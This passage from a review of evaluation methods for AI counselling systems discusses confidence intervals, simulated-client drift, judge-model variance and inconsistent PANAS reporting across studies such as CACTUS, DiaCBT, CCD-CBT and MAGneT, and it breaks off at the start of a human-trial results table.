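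Pairing helps because a client who ends with a high score after A tends to end with one after B too, and subtracting one score from the other removes what the two scores share. If 20 clients talked with A and a different 20 with B, and final scores had a standard deviation of 6 in each group, the interval would be −4.8 to +2.8, about twice as wide as with pairing. Miller also recommends calculating the sample size in advance. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 4, a study needs roughly 130 clients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference.

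A difference whose interval excludes zero can still be too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which define before the test how small a difference must be to count as negligible. If the researchers had set these bounds at ±2 points, the whole interval from −1.4 to −0.6 would lie within them, and they could report both that B scores reliably lower than A and that the two are equivalent for practical purposes.

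### Why 450 clients may count as fewer

These formulas treat each client as independent. In *CACTUS*, however, the 450 cases are 150 profiles with three attitudes each. If a person's history largely determines how much better B is than A, the difference will be nearly the same for all three versions of that person. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which grows as the results within a group become more alike.

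Different profiles can also produce near-copies. As *The Average Patient* found, simulated patients' answers vary far less than those of real people with the same total. Suppose that 450 clients really amount to 50 types, and that all clients of one type react almost identically. The standard deviation is still 4, but the interval now includes zero:

| Number of independent clients or types | 95% interval for B minus A |
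|---|---|
| 450 | −1.4 to −0.6 |
| 150 | −1.6 to −0.4 |
| 50 | −2.1 to +0.1 |
| 20 | −2.9 to +0.9 |

Running the same clients again has a similar limit. If the variance of the differences, 4² = 16, consists of 10 from lasting differences between clients and 6 from chance variation between runs, three runs for each of 20 clients reduce the variance to 10 + 6/3 = 12 and the standard error from 0.89 to 0.77. Sixty separate clients would need the same number of sessions and give a standard error of 0.52, if the clients really differed. Treating the 60 runs of 20 clients as 60 clients would make the confidence interval too narrow.

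Lowering the models' temperature is a poor way to remove variation between runs. Miller warns that this changes the models' behaviour and may bias the average. Lowering the temperature can also turn the randomness into larger differences between test items, which more runs won't reduce.

### What a narrow interval leaves out

Even a correct interval for 450 independent clients applies only to the simulator that produced them. Haase and colleagues compared six models playing the same five patients and divided the variance in their questionnaire scores by source. The model accounted for 49 per cent, the patient for 14 per cent and the amount of detail in the profile for 1 per cent. In 30 per cent of the pairings of questionnaire item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. A test with one client model could therefore look very precise but give a noticeably different result with another.

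The choice of judge adds error in the same way. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed ratings of whether chatbot replies were safe. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7 per cent. The wording of the prompt, taken alone, accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Mood ratings may divide up differently, but the arithmetic still applies:

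standard error² = (SD of the differences)² ÷ clients + (SD between judges)² ÷ judges

If switching judges typically moves the difference between A and B by 0.6 points, the interval with 450 clients and one judge becomes −2.2 to +0.2. Increasing the number of clients to 10,000 leaves it unchanged to one decimal place, because more clients don't reduce the variation between judges. Using three judges with 450 clients narrows it to −1.8 to −0.2. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of test items increased.

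*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes paraphrasing the scoring instructions to measure how their wording affects a judge's scores, since repeating the same prompt can't measure this. Even three versions give only an imprecise estimate of the effect.

### When the treatment changes the client

Running identical profiles through every condition may not keep the clients the same, as Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A profile specifies only some of a simulated client's traits, and the model fills in the rest from context, which includes the treatment. The treatment may therefore change traits that a real person would already have had before the trial began. If it does, the design loses its apparent advantage over a randomised trial, which is that the same client receives both treatments.

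Their example is a simulated 30-year-old man who talks with one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical detail, and the model simulating the man may start to play a serious athlete. The other speaks in general terms, and the model may play someone less active. If the man is happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be playing a man who is easier to please.

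Lin and colleagues call this "user drift" and treat it as a form of selection bias:

observed effect = true effect + selection bias

Suppose that system A's questions lead the model to play clients with milder problems, which could affect the comparison with neutral chat. The table shows average negative affect after each conversation for both kinds of client.

| | Clients as played with system A | Clients as played in neutral chat |
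|---|---|---|
| After system A | 22 | 23 |
| After neutral chat | 23 | 24 |

For either kind of client, A lowers the score by one point more than neutral chat does. But the experiment measures only two of the four scores, 22 for A and 24 for neutral chat, so A appears to be two points better. One of those two points comes from the change of client. Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for this, because the baseline was measured before the model had filled in the missing traits. Drift can also make an effect look smaller than it is.

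To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about things that the treatment shouldn't change, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. If the answers differ between conditions, the people probably do too. The researchers measure the gap with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × sum over all answers z of |P(z after treatment 1) − P(z after treatment 0)|

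Suppose the simulator plays Dana many times, and she reports previous counselling after 70 per cent of conversations with system A and 40 per cent of neutral chats. The total variation distance (TVD) is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A TVD of 0 means the two sets of answers match exactly, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Chance alone makes it slightly greater than 0 in any finite sample.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three experiments. The initial profiles contained only an age and a sex, taken from real survey respondents or from people in book and film datasets. In the survey experiment, the simulated person read a statement that presented border security as a high or low priority, then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, the person asked another model for a book or film to try. The researchers had instructed that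 model to discuss a particular title favourably or unfavourably, and after several turns the person rated how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, the researchers used 100 profiles and ran each 30 times in both conditions, but for Gemini 3 Flash they used 10 profiles and five runs.

The researchers found substantial drift before any adjustment, but the amount varied between models. In the film experiment, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B drifted very little. In a separate check with the book conversations, these two models were the worst at remembering their profiles afterwards. The researchers suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having the conversation. If that is right, a newer client model won't solve the problem and could make it worse.

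Some of the control questions in the survey experiment are problematic because they asked about the person's political party and views on terrorism and gun violence. A real person who has just read a statement about border security might answer some of these differently without having become someone else. Race and citizenship are safer choices, but they may miss changes in the traits that matter for the outcome.

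### Adjusting the profile

The proposed remedy is to add more detail to the simulated person's profile. After each condition, the researchers ask the simulated person about a further trait in a separate copy of the conversation. They pool the answers from both conditions, pick one at random, add it to the profile and restart both conversations. For example, Dana's profile might now specify in both conditions that she has never had counselling. The researchers repeat this with new traits until the TVD is small enough.

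Adding detail to the profiles often reduced the drift. In the survey experiment, the TVD fell as the profiles grew, and the estimated effect of the statement changed at first and then settled. For books and films, several models improved clearly, but GPT-OSS-20B barely changed. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased the drift for some models. Questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome were more useful.

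Lin and colleagues acknowledge that describing a trait in a prompt only approximates holding it fixed, and that some traits always remain unspecified. They also caution that each added detail may narrow the range of people in the test, and that a model's responses may not reflect all of a long profile. They add that an estimate that has stabilized may still be wrong, since the experiments didn't check it against the effect in real people.

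Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already described the underlying problem and a drawback of this remedy, which is that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. If Dana's profile says she has never had counselling, she may bring it up constantly or treat it as the key to her problem.

The experiments didn't involve counselling. Drift may be smaller in counselling tests because a CACTUS intake form specifies much more than an age and a sex, which leaves less for the model to invent. But counsellors also ask about the details a profile omits. Evaluators could check for drift by asking each client, in a separate copy of the finished conversation, about facts settled before the session, such as how long the problem has lasted or how well they slept last month.

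### What a sound protocol reports

In a sound protocol, evaluators fix the profiles, turn limits and stopping rule before the test, use them in every condition, and publish them with the prompts, model versions and number of runs per client. Testing systems A and B and neutral chat on 150 profiles, with two client models and two runs each, takes 150 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,800 sessions. Three judge models can then score every transcript. Results for each client model and judge should appear separately as well as averaged, so readers can see whether B's lead depends on one of them. Messing suggests running a small pilot with many combinations to find where most of the variation comes from before spending the rest of the budget.

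The comparison procedure also needs testing. In a null test, researchers run one system twice and compare the results as if they came from two systems. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, warns that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. If two runs of the same system differ by a point, another system's one-point lead is weak evidence that it is better. A positive control compares counsellors known to differ in quality, such as a competent one and a deliberately dismissive one. The ClientCAST test by Wang and colleagues, which used human sessions of high and low quality, served a similar purpose.

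Each net change should have an interval that accounts for repeated runs and related profiles. Researchers also need to correct for the number of tests. Making five comparisons on each of two PANAS scores for each of three client attitudes requires 30 tests. If no system had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent.

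Haase and colleagues used the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest of m values must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With three p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first passes and the second fails, so the third also fails even though it is below its own limit.

Evaluators should also report the share of clients who get worse, both from baseline and compared with the control. In the worked example, negative affect is on average 2 points lower after A than after neutral chat. If the differences for individual clients follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, about 31 per cent of clients end with higher negative affect after A than after neutral chat. Some of these clients will have done worse by chance, which repeated sessions with the same client can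 reveal. Others may do worse with A every time, and their transcripts are the ones to read first.

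## Score changes reported with simulated clients

Researchers have published PANAS changes for more than a dozen counselling systems that talked with simulated clients, and nearly all of the changes are improvements. Their sizes are harder to compare because some papers report totals, others report means per item, and several don't name the unit. Depending on the unit, a system can appear to have changed its clients' affect greatly or hardly at all.

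### The unit in the CACTUS results

In the CACTUS test, GPT-3.5-Turbo played the 450 clients and GPT-4o inferred their mood. Lee and colleagues compared CAMEL with two other systems. These are the average changes in positive affect (PA) and negative affect (NA), with 150 clients for each attitude:

| Counselling system | Positive attitude, PA | Positive attitude, NA | Neutral attitude, PA | Neutral attitude, NA | Negative attitude, PA | Negative attitude, NA |
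|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +0.71 | −0.55 | +0.73 | −0.40 | +0.39 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3 trained on Psych8k | +0.74 | −0.34 | +0.58 | −0.30 | +0.54 | −0.43 |
| CAMEL (Llama 3) | +1.17 | −0.49 | +0.94 | −0.41 | +0.65 | −0.10 |

The published table has no unit, but Lee and colleagues define a PANAS score as the sum of the ratings, which suggests that the table shows totals. CAMEL's best result would then be a rise of just over one point on a scale from 10 to 50.

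Two pieces of evidence suggest that the changes are means per item instead. The first is the clients' implied starting scores. With CAMEL, clients averaged 28.4 for positive affect and 22.5 for negative affect, which must be totals because a mean per item can't exceed 5. CAMEL's average changes across the three attitudes were +0.92 and −0.33. If the averages are final scores and the changes are also totals, the clients began at 27.5 and 22.8. Their positive affect would then have been almost as high as that of the students in the original PANAS study, who averaged 29.7 for "right now", even though the clients' intake forms describe people in trouble. If the changes are means per item, the clients began at 19.2 and 25.8, which is more believable. The clients in *Steering the Compass* began with similar positive affect, at 20.4.

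The other evidence comes from *MAGneT*, which ran the CACTUS counselling method on the same 450 cases, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The paper states that its scores are means per item. Positive affect rose by 0.86 for clients with a positive attitude and by 0.64 for neutral ones, much the same as in the original test.

Neither argument is proof, but together they make it more likely that the scores are means per item. If so, CAMEL's rise of 1.17 equals 11.7 points on the total score, a very large change. Its fall of 0.10 in negative affect for clients with a negative attitude equals one point, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall of 0.48 equals almost five.

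Of the three systems, CAMEL raised positive affect the most but, averaged over the attitudes, lowered negative affect the least (0.33, against 0.36 for the Psych8k model and 0.48 for GPT-3.5-Turbo). Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that CAMEL leads clients to look at their thoughts from several perspectives rather than trying to change those thoughts directly. GPT-3.5-Turbo also counselled a client played by the same model, which could have helped it.

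### The same systems in two experiments

Two later papers, *DiaCBT* and *CCD-CBT*, tested four of the same counselling systems, so their results show how much a score depends on the experiment. Both took their clients' problems from C2D2, a Chinese collection of everyday situations and the distorted thoughts they provoke, and gave the client model almost identical instructions.

*DiaCBT* used 140 cases, 20 for each of seven kinds of distorted thinking. GPT-4o scored the clients' mood, and either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini played the clients (the paper gives both in different places). *CCD-CBT* used 50 cases with three attitudes each, making 150 clients, and GPT-4o-mini both played the clients and scored their mood.

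Neither results table has a unit, but the changes in the *CCD-CBT* table appear to be in PANAS totals rather than means per item. Totals are whole numbers, so the average change for 50 clients must be a multiple of 1/50, or 0.02. All 36 changes in the table are multiples of 0.02, which would be extremely unlikely if they were means per item. The largest change, +5.98, also rules out means per item, because a score between 1 and 5 can't rise by more than 4.

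*DiaCBT* reports 14 average score changes for 140 simulated clients. If these were changes in total questionnaire scores, which are whole numbers, each average would be a multiple of 1/140, but ten of them are not. For example, one is a rise of 1.445, which lies between 202/140 (1.443) and 203/140 (1.450). The changes are probably averages per questionnaire item, unless the researchers left out some clients or scored some more than once.

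The next table converts all results to means per item and averages the *CCD-CBT* results over the three attitudes. PsyChat, SoulChat, MeChat and CPsyCounX are Chinese models for counselling or emotional support, and SoulChat2.0 is a later model trained on CBT conversations.

| Counselling system | *DiaCBT*, PA | *DiaCBT*, NA | *CCD-CBT*, PA | *CCD-CBT*, NA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyChat | +1.45 | −1.21 | +0.19 | −0.17 |
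| CAMEL | +1.31 | −1.04 | +0.09 | −0.13 |
| SoulChat | +1.14 | −0.99 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| MeChat | +1.03 | −0.95 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| CPsyCounX | +1.18 | −0.91 | – | – |
| SoulChat2.0 | – | – | +0.32 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | +1.11 | −1.12 | – | – |
| The paper's own model | +1.68 | −1.02 | +0.46 | −0.18 |

For the four systems tested in both papers, positive affect rises 7 to 14 times more in *DiaCBT* than in the other paper. No two systems within either paper differ by nearly as much. The papers use different judge models, client attitudes and scoring prompts, and it is unclear from the papers which of these differences matters most. The comparison also assumes that the *DiaCBT* changes are not totals. If they were, the two papers would roughly agree, with PsyChat at +1.4 points in one and +1.9 in the other.

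The systems rank in the same order whichever unit is used. PsyChat raised positive affect the most of the four in both experiments, while CAMEL came second in one and narrowly last in the other. *CCD-CBT* evaluated CACTUS in both English and Chinese translation and kept the higher score for each measure. This may have helped CAMEL, so language alone may not explain its last place.

*CCD-CBT* may understate the falls in negative affect because of a mistake in its prompts. The printed prompt for the first score omits "jittery" and "afraid", while the prompt for the later score includes all ten negative words. If the researchers used the prompts as printed and added up the ratings, every later total included two extra ratings of at least 1. The true falls would then be at least two points larger than reported, a difference greater than the average reported fall for any system. The error would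 affect all the systems alike.

The text of *CCD-CBT* also wrongly states that, for clients with a negative attitude, its model reduced negative affect more than any rival system did. The reported reduction was 0.96 points on the total, but the paper's own table shows reductions of 1.84 for PsyChat and 1.52 for CAMEL.

### Longer conversations and larger gains

Simulated clients' positive affect rose most with the model trained on the *DiaCBT* dialogues, which also had the longest conversations. These averaged 12.1 turns, compared with 6.7 for the same Qwen model without that training and 5.6 for MeChat. Across the seven systems, the average number of turns correlated at 0.95 with the average rise in positive affect, but at only 0.36 with the average fall in negative affect.

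Seven systems are too few to prove much. The relationship may arise because a client with more turns has more chances to write something hopeful, which the judge then reads, or because good counselling keeps the client talking longer. The researchers count longer conversations as a positive result. Fixing the number of turns for every system would separate the two explanations, as would a neutral chat of 12 turns.

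The untrained Qwen model is the closest thing to a control in this experiment. Compared with it, the trained model raised positive affect by 0.56 more but reduced negative affect by 0.10 less. The trained model had a much larger lead in success rate, with a grader model counting 77 per cent of its sessions as successful, compared with 44 per cent for the untrained model. The success rates alone do not reflect the untrained model's slightly greater reduction in negative affect.

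### Clients with a negative attitude

The client's attitude can affect a mood score more than the choice of counselling system. The clearest example is *MAGneT*, which splits the counsellor's job among several prompts. Five each draft a reply using one technique, such as reflecting the client's words or asking a question. Another chooses the techniques that suit the moment, another writes a CBT plan for the session, and the last combines the drafts into one reply.

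The researchers compared this arrangement with two single-counsellor methods, one adapted from Psych8k and one from CACTUS. Llama 3 8B played the clients in conversations of 40 turns, and GPT-4o scored them. Each method produced between 442 and 450 usable sessions. The researchers also removed parts of MAGneT to see what each contributed. These changes are means per item:

| Method | Positive attitude, PA | Positive attitude, NA | Neutral attitude, PA | Neutral attitude, NA | Negative attitude, PA | Negative attitude, NA |
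|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych8k method | +1.12 | −0.78 | +0.80 | −0.43 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| CACTUS method | +0.86 | −0.64 | +0.64 | −0.45 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| MAGneT | +1.13 | −0.73 | +0.82 | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| MAGneT without the CBT plan | +1.14 | −0.84 | +0.78 | −0.45 | −0.12 | −0.33 |
| MAGneT without the choice of techniques | +1.08 | −0.73 | +0.78 | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| MAGneT without either | +0.98 | −0.79 | +0.72 | −0.47 | −0.19 | −0.30 |

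With MAGneT, positive affect rose by 1.13 for clients with a positive attitude and fell by 0.15 for clients with a negative one, a difference of 1.28. For each client attitude, the three complete methods differed by at most 0.27 on either score.

The mix of clients can therefore change which method scores better. With willing clients, MAGneT leads the Psych8k method on positive affect by a negligible 0.01. With equal numbers of clients with each of the three attitudes, the Psych8k method leads on both scores, with average changes of +0.64 and −0.50 compared with +0.60 and −0.46. The Psych8k method is also much simpler. MAGneT needed 3.6 times as much generated text and computing time as the single-counsellor methods.

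The researchers suspect that the judge model's scores were unfair to MAGneT. CBT and reflective techniques often challenge reluctant clients, who then express more negative feelings in the conversation. The judge may therefore give a worse mood score even when the counselling was appropriate. To test this, they asked clinical psychologists to compare MAGneT and Psych8k sessions with negative-attitude clients. The psychologists preferred MAGneT in 76 to 91 per cent of 34 comparisons on each of nine criteria, including safety and supportiveness.

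The researchers conclude that bias in the judge explains the lower mood scores. The psychologists' preference is good evidence that MAGneT's counselling was better, but none of the nine criteria covered the client's mood at the end of the session. A reluctant client might receive better counselling and still finish more upset. The psychologists would need to fill in PANAS for the same clients to check the mood scores for bias.

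Removing the CBT plan seemed to help clients with a negative attitude, whose negative affect fell by 0.33 instead of 0.25. The researchers suggest that CBT leads these clients to explore their feelings more deeply, which may help them understand themselves but can also increase their distress. The evidence is weak because the difference is less than one point on the total score and wasn't statistically significant. Removing the plan also made negative affect fall further for clients with a positive attitude (0.84 instead of 0.73) and a neutral one (0.45 instead of 0.41), so any effect isn't limited to clients with a negative attitude.

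The researchers found a stronger result when they trained Llama 3 8B on each method's sessions and tested the three resulting models on 50 other profiles, again with all three attitudes. For clients with a positive attitude, the model trained on MAGneT sessions reduced negative affect by 1.10, compared with 0.88 for the Psych8k model and 0.79 for the CACTUS model. For clients with a negative attitude, it lowered positive affect by 0.31, compared with 0.03 and 0.13 for the other two. All these differences were statistically significant. A developer who tested only clients with a positive attitude would have chosen the MAGneT-trained model without learning that it lowered positive affect the most in clients with a negative attitude.

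Negative-attitude clients gained positive affect in the CACTUS and CCD-CBT experiments, though usually less than willing clients did. The losses in MAGneT may come partly from its use of Llama 3 8B to play clients, since the other two experiments used different models. Llama 3 8B might portray reluctance more realistically, or it might just make clients more stubborn.

### Change over several sessions

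A single session can't show whether a system keeps helping. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* follows 100 simulated clients through six sessions with versions of Llama 3 8B trained on different counselling datasets. One version, MusPsy-Model, was trained on conversations that the researchers built from published case reports on 1,400 clients. After each session, it writes notes on the client, which it uses to set new goals before the next one. GPT-4o rates the client's mood after every session.

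A chart of the results shows that clients of MusPsy-Model kept improving on both PANAS scores, and that their negative affect had fallen considerably by the sixth session. Clients of the other models stopped improving after about two sessions. The researchers found that these models were largely repeating the previous session, a fault that a one-session test would not reveal.

Memory and planning seem to account for much of the advantage. When the researchers trained the model only to conduct sessions and told it nothing about earlier ones except how many there had been, its results were significantly worse. It still did better than some competing systems, and the researchers attribute this to the quality of their training conversations.

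The rising scores could partly reflect the client's own record of its progress. After each session, the client model updates a description of its state, which becomes part of its instructions for the next session. If the first update is too hopeful, the client starts the second session in a better mood than it should, and the error can grow. This can't be the whole explanation, because every system's client kept such a record and most of the clients stopped improving. But it makes the size of the total improvement hard to trust. The researchers also acknowledge that they gave too little attention to clients who resist treatment.

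### General-purpose models with little between them

When counselling systems are all reasonably capable, their mood scores can be almost the same. In Wang and colleagues' *Steering the Compass*, a strategy-trained fine-tune of Ministral 8B beat GPT-4o by only 0.13 per item on each score.

With 20 clients, a difference of 0.13 is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the paired differences is below about 0.28 (2.09 × 0.28 ÷ √20 = 0.13), or 2.8 points on the total. The 20 clients would have to respond very similarly for the standard deviation to be that small, so the strategy-trained model's lead could easily be due to chance.

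A different kind of experiment also found little difference between the systems. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 as advisers to simulated people in a crisis, each of whom had just learned that a close relative had dementia. The experiment used seven simulated people but only five personality profiles, since it repeated two of the profiles with only the age or gender changed.

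Before comparing the advisers, the researchers checked whether the simulated people showed their assigned personalities. The profiles covered ten characteristics, including personality traits, ways of coping, resilience and reactance (a tendency to resist advice). Four judge models rated each characteristic from the conversations, without seeing the profiles. When GPT-4.1 played the help-seekers, these ratings correlated with the assigned levels at 0.78 (95 per cent interval 0.68 to 0.85).

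In a control condition, the researchers removed the personality profile but kept the person's age, gender and situation, and the correlation dropped to 0.41 (0.25 to 0.58). Some of the apparent success therefore came from the situation, since anyone might expect a distressed relative to have certain traits, but the profile clearly added something. Even with the profile, the judges' rating fell in the intended band (low, medium or high) only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without it.

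In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 played all seven help-seekers and GPT-5.4 did the rating. The four advisers were indistinguishable on affect and perceived stress, the measures of emotional stabilisation. All four also wrote too much, talked more than they listened, and started solving the problem before they had explored it.

An experiment with only seven help-seekers can miss a moderate difference, so this result doesn't show that the four models are equally good. It does suggest that a mood score is an imprecise way to choose between them. A developer can find specific problems to fix, such as offering solutions too early, in the record of what the advisers did.

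### The results side by side

The table below gives the lowest and highest average score changes in each experiment, converted to means per item. For *MAGneT*, it covers only the three complete methods.

| Study | Client model | Scorer | Clients | Systems | Change in PA | Change in NA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (CACTUS) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | 150 profiles, 3 attitudes | 3 | +0.39 to +1.17 | −0.10 to −0.55 |
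| *MAGneT* | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 150 profiles, 3 attitudes | 3 | −0.15 to +1.13 | −0.25 to −0.78 |
| *DiaCBT* | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 140 | 7 | +1.03 to +1.68 | −0.91 to −1.21 |
| *CCD-CBT* | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 50 profiles, 3 attitudes | 6 | +0.01 to +0.60 | −0.02 to −0.25 |
| Wang and colleagues (*Steering the Compass*) | GPT-4o | A judge model | 20 | 2 | +0.93 to +1.06 | −1.39 to −1.52 |
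| *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 100, six sessions each | Several | Chart only | Chart only |
| Fonseca and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 7 | 4 | No clear difference between systems | No clear difference between systems |

Of the 126 average score changes in the first five papers, 117 are improvements. The other nine are all falls in positive affect among MAGneT's negative-attitude clients. The total counts both scores, each client attitude, and MAGneT's trained and cut-down versions separately.

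General-purpose models without counselling training produce most of the improvement in positive affect that counselling-trained models do. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced about two thirds of CAMEL's average rise, the Qwen model without counselling training produced about two thirds of the DiaCBT model's, and GPT-4o produced almost nine tenths of the strategy-trained model's. One would expect this if simulated clients improved after any competent and friendly conversation.

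The differences between the leading systems are mostly small. Averaged over attitudes, the best system in each of the five papers beat the second best by 0.04 to 0.30 per item on positive affect and by 0.01 to 0.13 on negative affect. The largest lead, CAMEL's 0.30, would matter if it also appeared with other clients and judges. However, only *MAGneT*'s results table marks which differences are statistically significant.

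New systems also tend to do better on positive affect than on negative affect. In four of the five papers, the researchers' own system had the largest average rise in positive affect. Only two of those systems also had the largest fall in negative affect, and in *CCD-CBT* the margin was about 0.01. This may be because CBT sessions often end with a plan. A client who agrees to try something new gives the judge a reason to raise ratings of "determined", "interested" and "active", but may say nothing to suggest they are less ashamed or afraid.

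None of these experiments compared counselling with no session or a neutral chat, so they can't show how much of the improvement would have appeared without counselling.

### Why EmoLLM, CACTUS and MIND cannot be ranked

Nobody seems to have tested EmoLLM, CACTUS and MIND on the same simulated clients and measured PANAS scores before and after the sessions, with or without a control. CAMEL is the only system from the three projects in the results above. EmoLLM's developers used word overlap and MIND's used practitioners' ratings, and neither measure can be converted into a PANAS change.

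An indirect comparison would need a system that appears in two experiments. If researchers tested EmoLLM alongside PsyChat, for example, they could use the *DiaCBT* results to compare EmoLLM with CAMEL. But that comparison would be weak, because PsyChat's lead over CAMEL on positive affect was 0.14 per item in *DiaCBT* and 0.10 in *CCD-CBT*, while both systems' scores differed by more than 1 between the two papers. MIND would be even harder to compare, because its client needs different instructions from those used in any of these tests.

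## Trials with human participants

A better mood score for a simulated client is useful only if it predicts that people will feel better too. Researchers could test this by giving the same counselling systems to simulated clients and to people, and having both complete PANAS before and after the conversation. Nobody seems to have done this. One study used the same eight systems with both groups but collected ratings only after the session. Other studies measured people's mood before and after a conversation, or followed their symptoms for weeks, but didn't run a matching test with simulated clients.

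### The same eight systems with simulated clients and people

*Reframe Your Life Story* compared Interactive Narrative Therapist (INT), a narrative-therapy system, with seven general-purpose models. Narrative therapy helps people separate a problem from who they are and tell a different story about their lives. INT runs on GPT-4o and, before writing each reply, plans how deep the conversation should go.

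For the simulated test, GPT-4o played the 260 clients. It then took the role of a strict supervisor and rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as whether the client felt safe enough to talk. For the human test, the researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each system without telling them which one it was. These participants were 18 to 30 years old and mostly students. They talked about a personal problem for at least half an hour, then rated the session on the same four qualities.

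The researchers also measured "innovative moments", in which a client contradicts the old, problem-filled story. For example, someone who has always put others first might say that their own feelings matter too. The score is the share of the words in a conversation that belong to such moments. GPT-4o identified them in the simulated sessions, and two trained researchers did so in ten human sessions per system.

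| System | Average rating, simulated clients | Average rating, people | Innovative moments, simulated clients | Innovative moments, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT | 3.71 | 3.25 | 35.1% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.57 | 2.59 | 36.2% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 2.72 | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3.26 | 2.35 | 31.4% | 19.3% |
| GLM-4-plus | 3.23 | 2.52 | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.13 | 2.70 | 23.1% | 21.8% |
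| Doubao-1.5-pro | 3.00 | 2.33 | 42.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.53 | 2.28 | 36.3% | 19.4% |

INT had the highest average rating from both groups, and Doubao and Gemini had the lowest. In between, DeepSeek fell from second to fourth and Claude rose from sixth to third. The rank correlation across all eight systems is 0.79, but it drops to 0.68 without INT. With only seven systems, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. A developer who relied on the simulated test would have chosen the right winner but misjudged DeepSeek and Claude.

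The human ranking is uncertain too. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between the mean ratings of two groups of 20 people would have a standard error of about 0.25. GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and GLM are all within 0.20 of one another, so another 80 people might have ranked them differently. INT's lead of 0.53 is more likely to be real.

For innovative moments, the two tests ranked the systems very differently (rank correlation −0.55), with Doubao first among simulated clients but last among human participants. The seven general-purpose models scored almost the same with human participants (19.2 to 21.9 per cent), so their order there means little, but their scores varied widely with simulated clients (23.1 to 42.1 per cent). The researchers suggest that the simulated clients were too compliant and made only superficial progress. A judge model's PANAS ratings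 could have the same weakness.

INT's lead in innovative moments with people may be partly due to its short replies, because the score counts the counsellor's words in the total. In a follow-up with 30 people, INT's replies averaged 66 words and the participants' messages 39, so the participants wrote about 37 per cent of the conversation. With GPT-4o, the averages were 113 and 32 words, and the participants wrote about 22 per cent.

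The comparison is also limited because both the client and the rater differed between the simulated and human sessions. GPT-4o rated the simulated sessions, while human participants rated their own. If GPT-4o had also rated the human transcripts, the researchers could have seen whether the simulated clients or the judge model caused the disagreement.

### PANAS before and after one conversation

*HealMe* tested chatbots with only six volunteers, who completed PANAS before and after the conversation. Two used HealMe, two used Llama 2 (the model HealMe was built from) and two used ChatGLM3. Another two people stayed in the therapy room without a chatbot and filled in the questionnaire twice, 30 minutes apart. Negative affect changed by 44 per cent with ChatGLM3, 41 per cent with HealMe, 21 per cent with Llama 2 and 10 per cent without a chatbot. These results don't match the simulated test,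 in which two psychologists rated HealMe's counselling highest overall and ChatGLM3's lowest.

Two people per model are too few to show which model is better. Even if both HealMe clients had improved more than both Llama 2 clients, the difference could be due to chance. Four people can be divided evenly between two models in six ways, so random assignment would produce this result one time in six if the models were equally good. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' starting scores, but with groups this small, a large difference could easily go undetected.

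The percentages are also hard to interpret. The formula uses the absolute size of each change, so a client who got worse would raise the figure as much as one who got better. It then divides by the starting score, so the same change gives a higher percentage for someone who starts low. A six-point change is 40 per cent of 15 but 20 per cent of 30, and ChatGLM3's two clients had less negative emotion to begin with. Clients were also told to rate their feelings over the past week, which a short conversation can't alter. The researchers say they didn't intend to compare the size of the changes between models. The volunteers' comments are more informative. One said that ChatGLM3 felt more like a search engine than a therapist, although that person's negative feelings had eased.

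In *CRISP*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial in Chinese. They selected 90 volunteers from 200 applicants by their PANAS scores and randomly assigned each to one of three chatbots. One was the researchers' own model, CRISPERS-14B, which practises cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT that revises unhelpful thoughts. The user gives evidence for a thought, and the chatbot looks for flaws and offers evidence against it. The other two were GPT-4o, prompted to use the same method, and Emohaa, a commercial emotional-support model.

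The participants talked about a recent bad experience for as long as they wanted. The table gives their average PANAS totals.

| Chatbot | Positive affect before | Positive affect after | Change | Negative affect before | Negative affect after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
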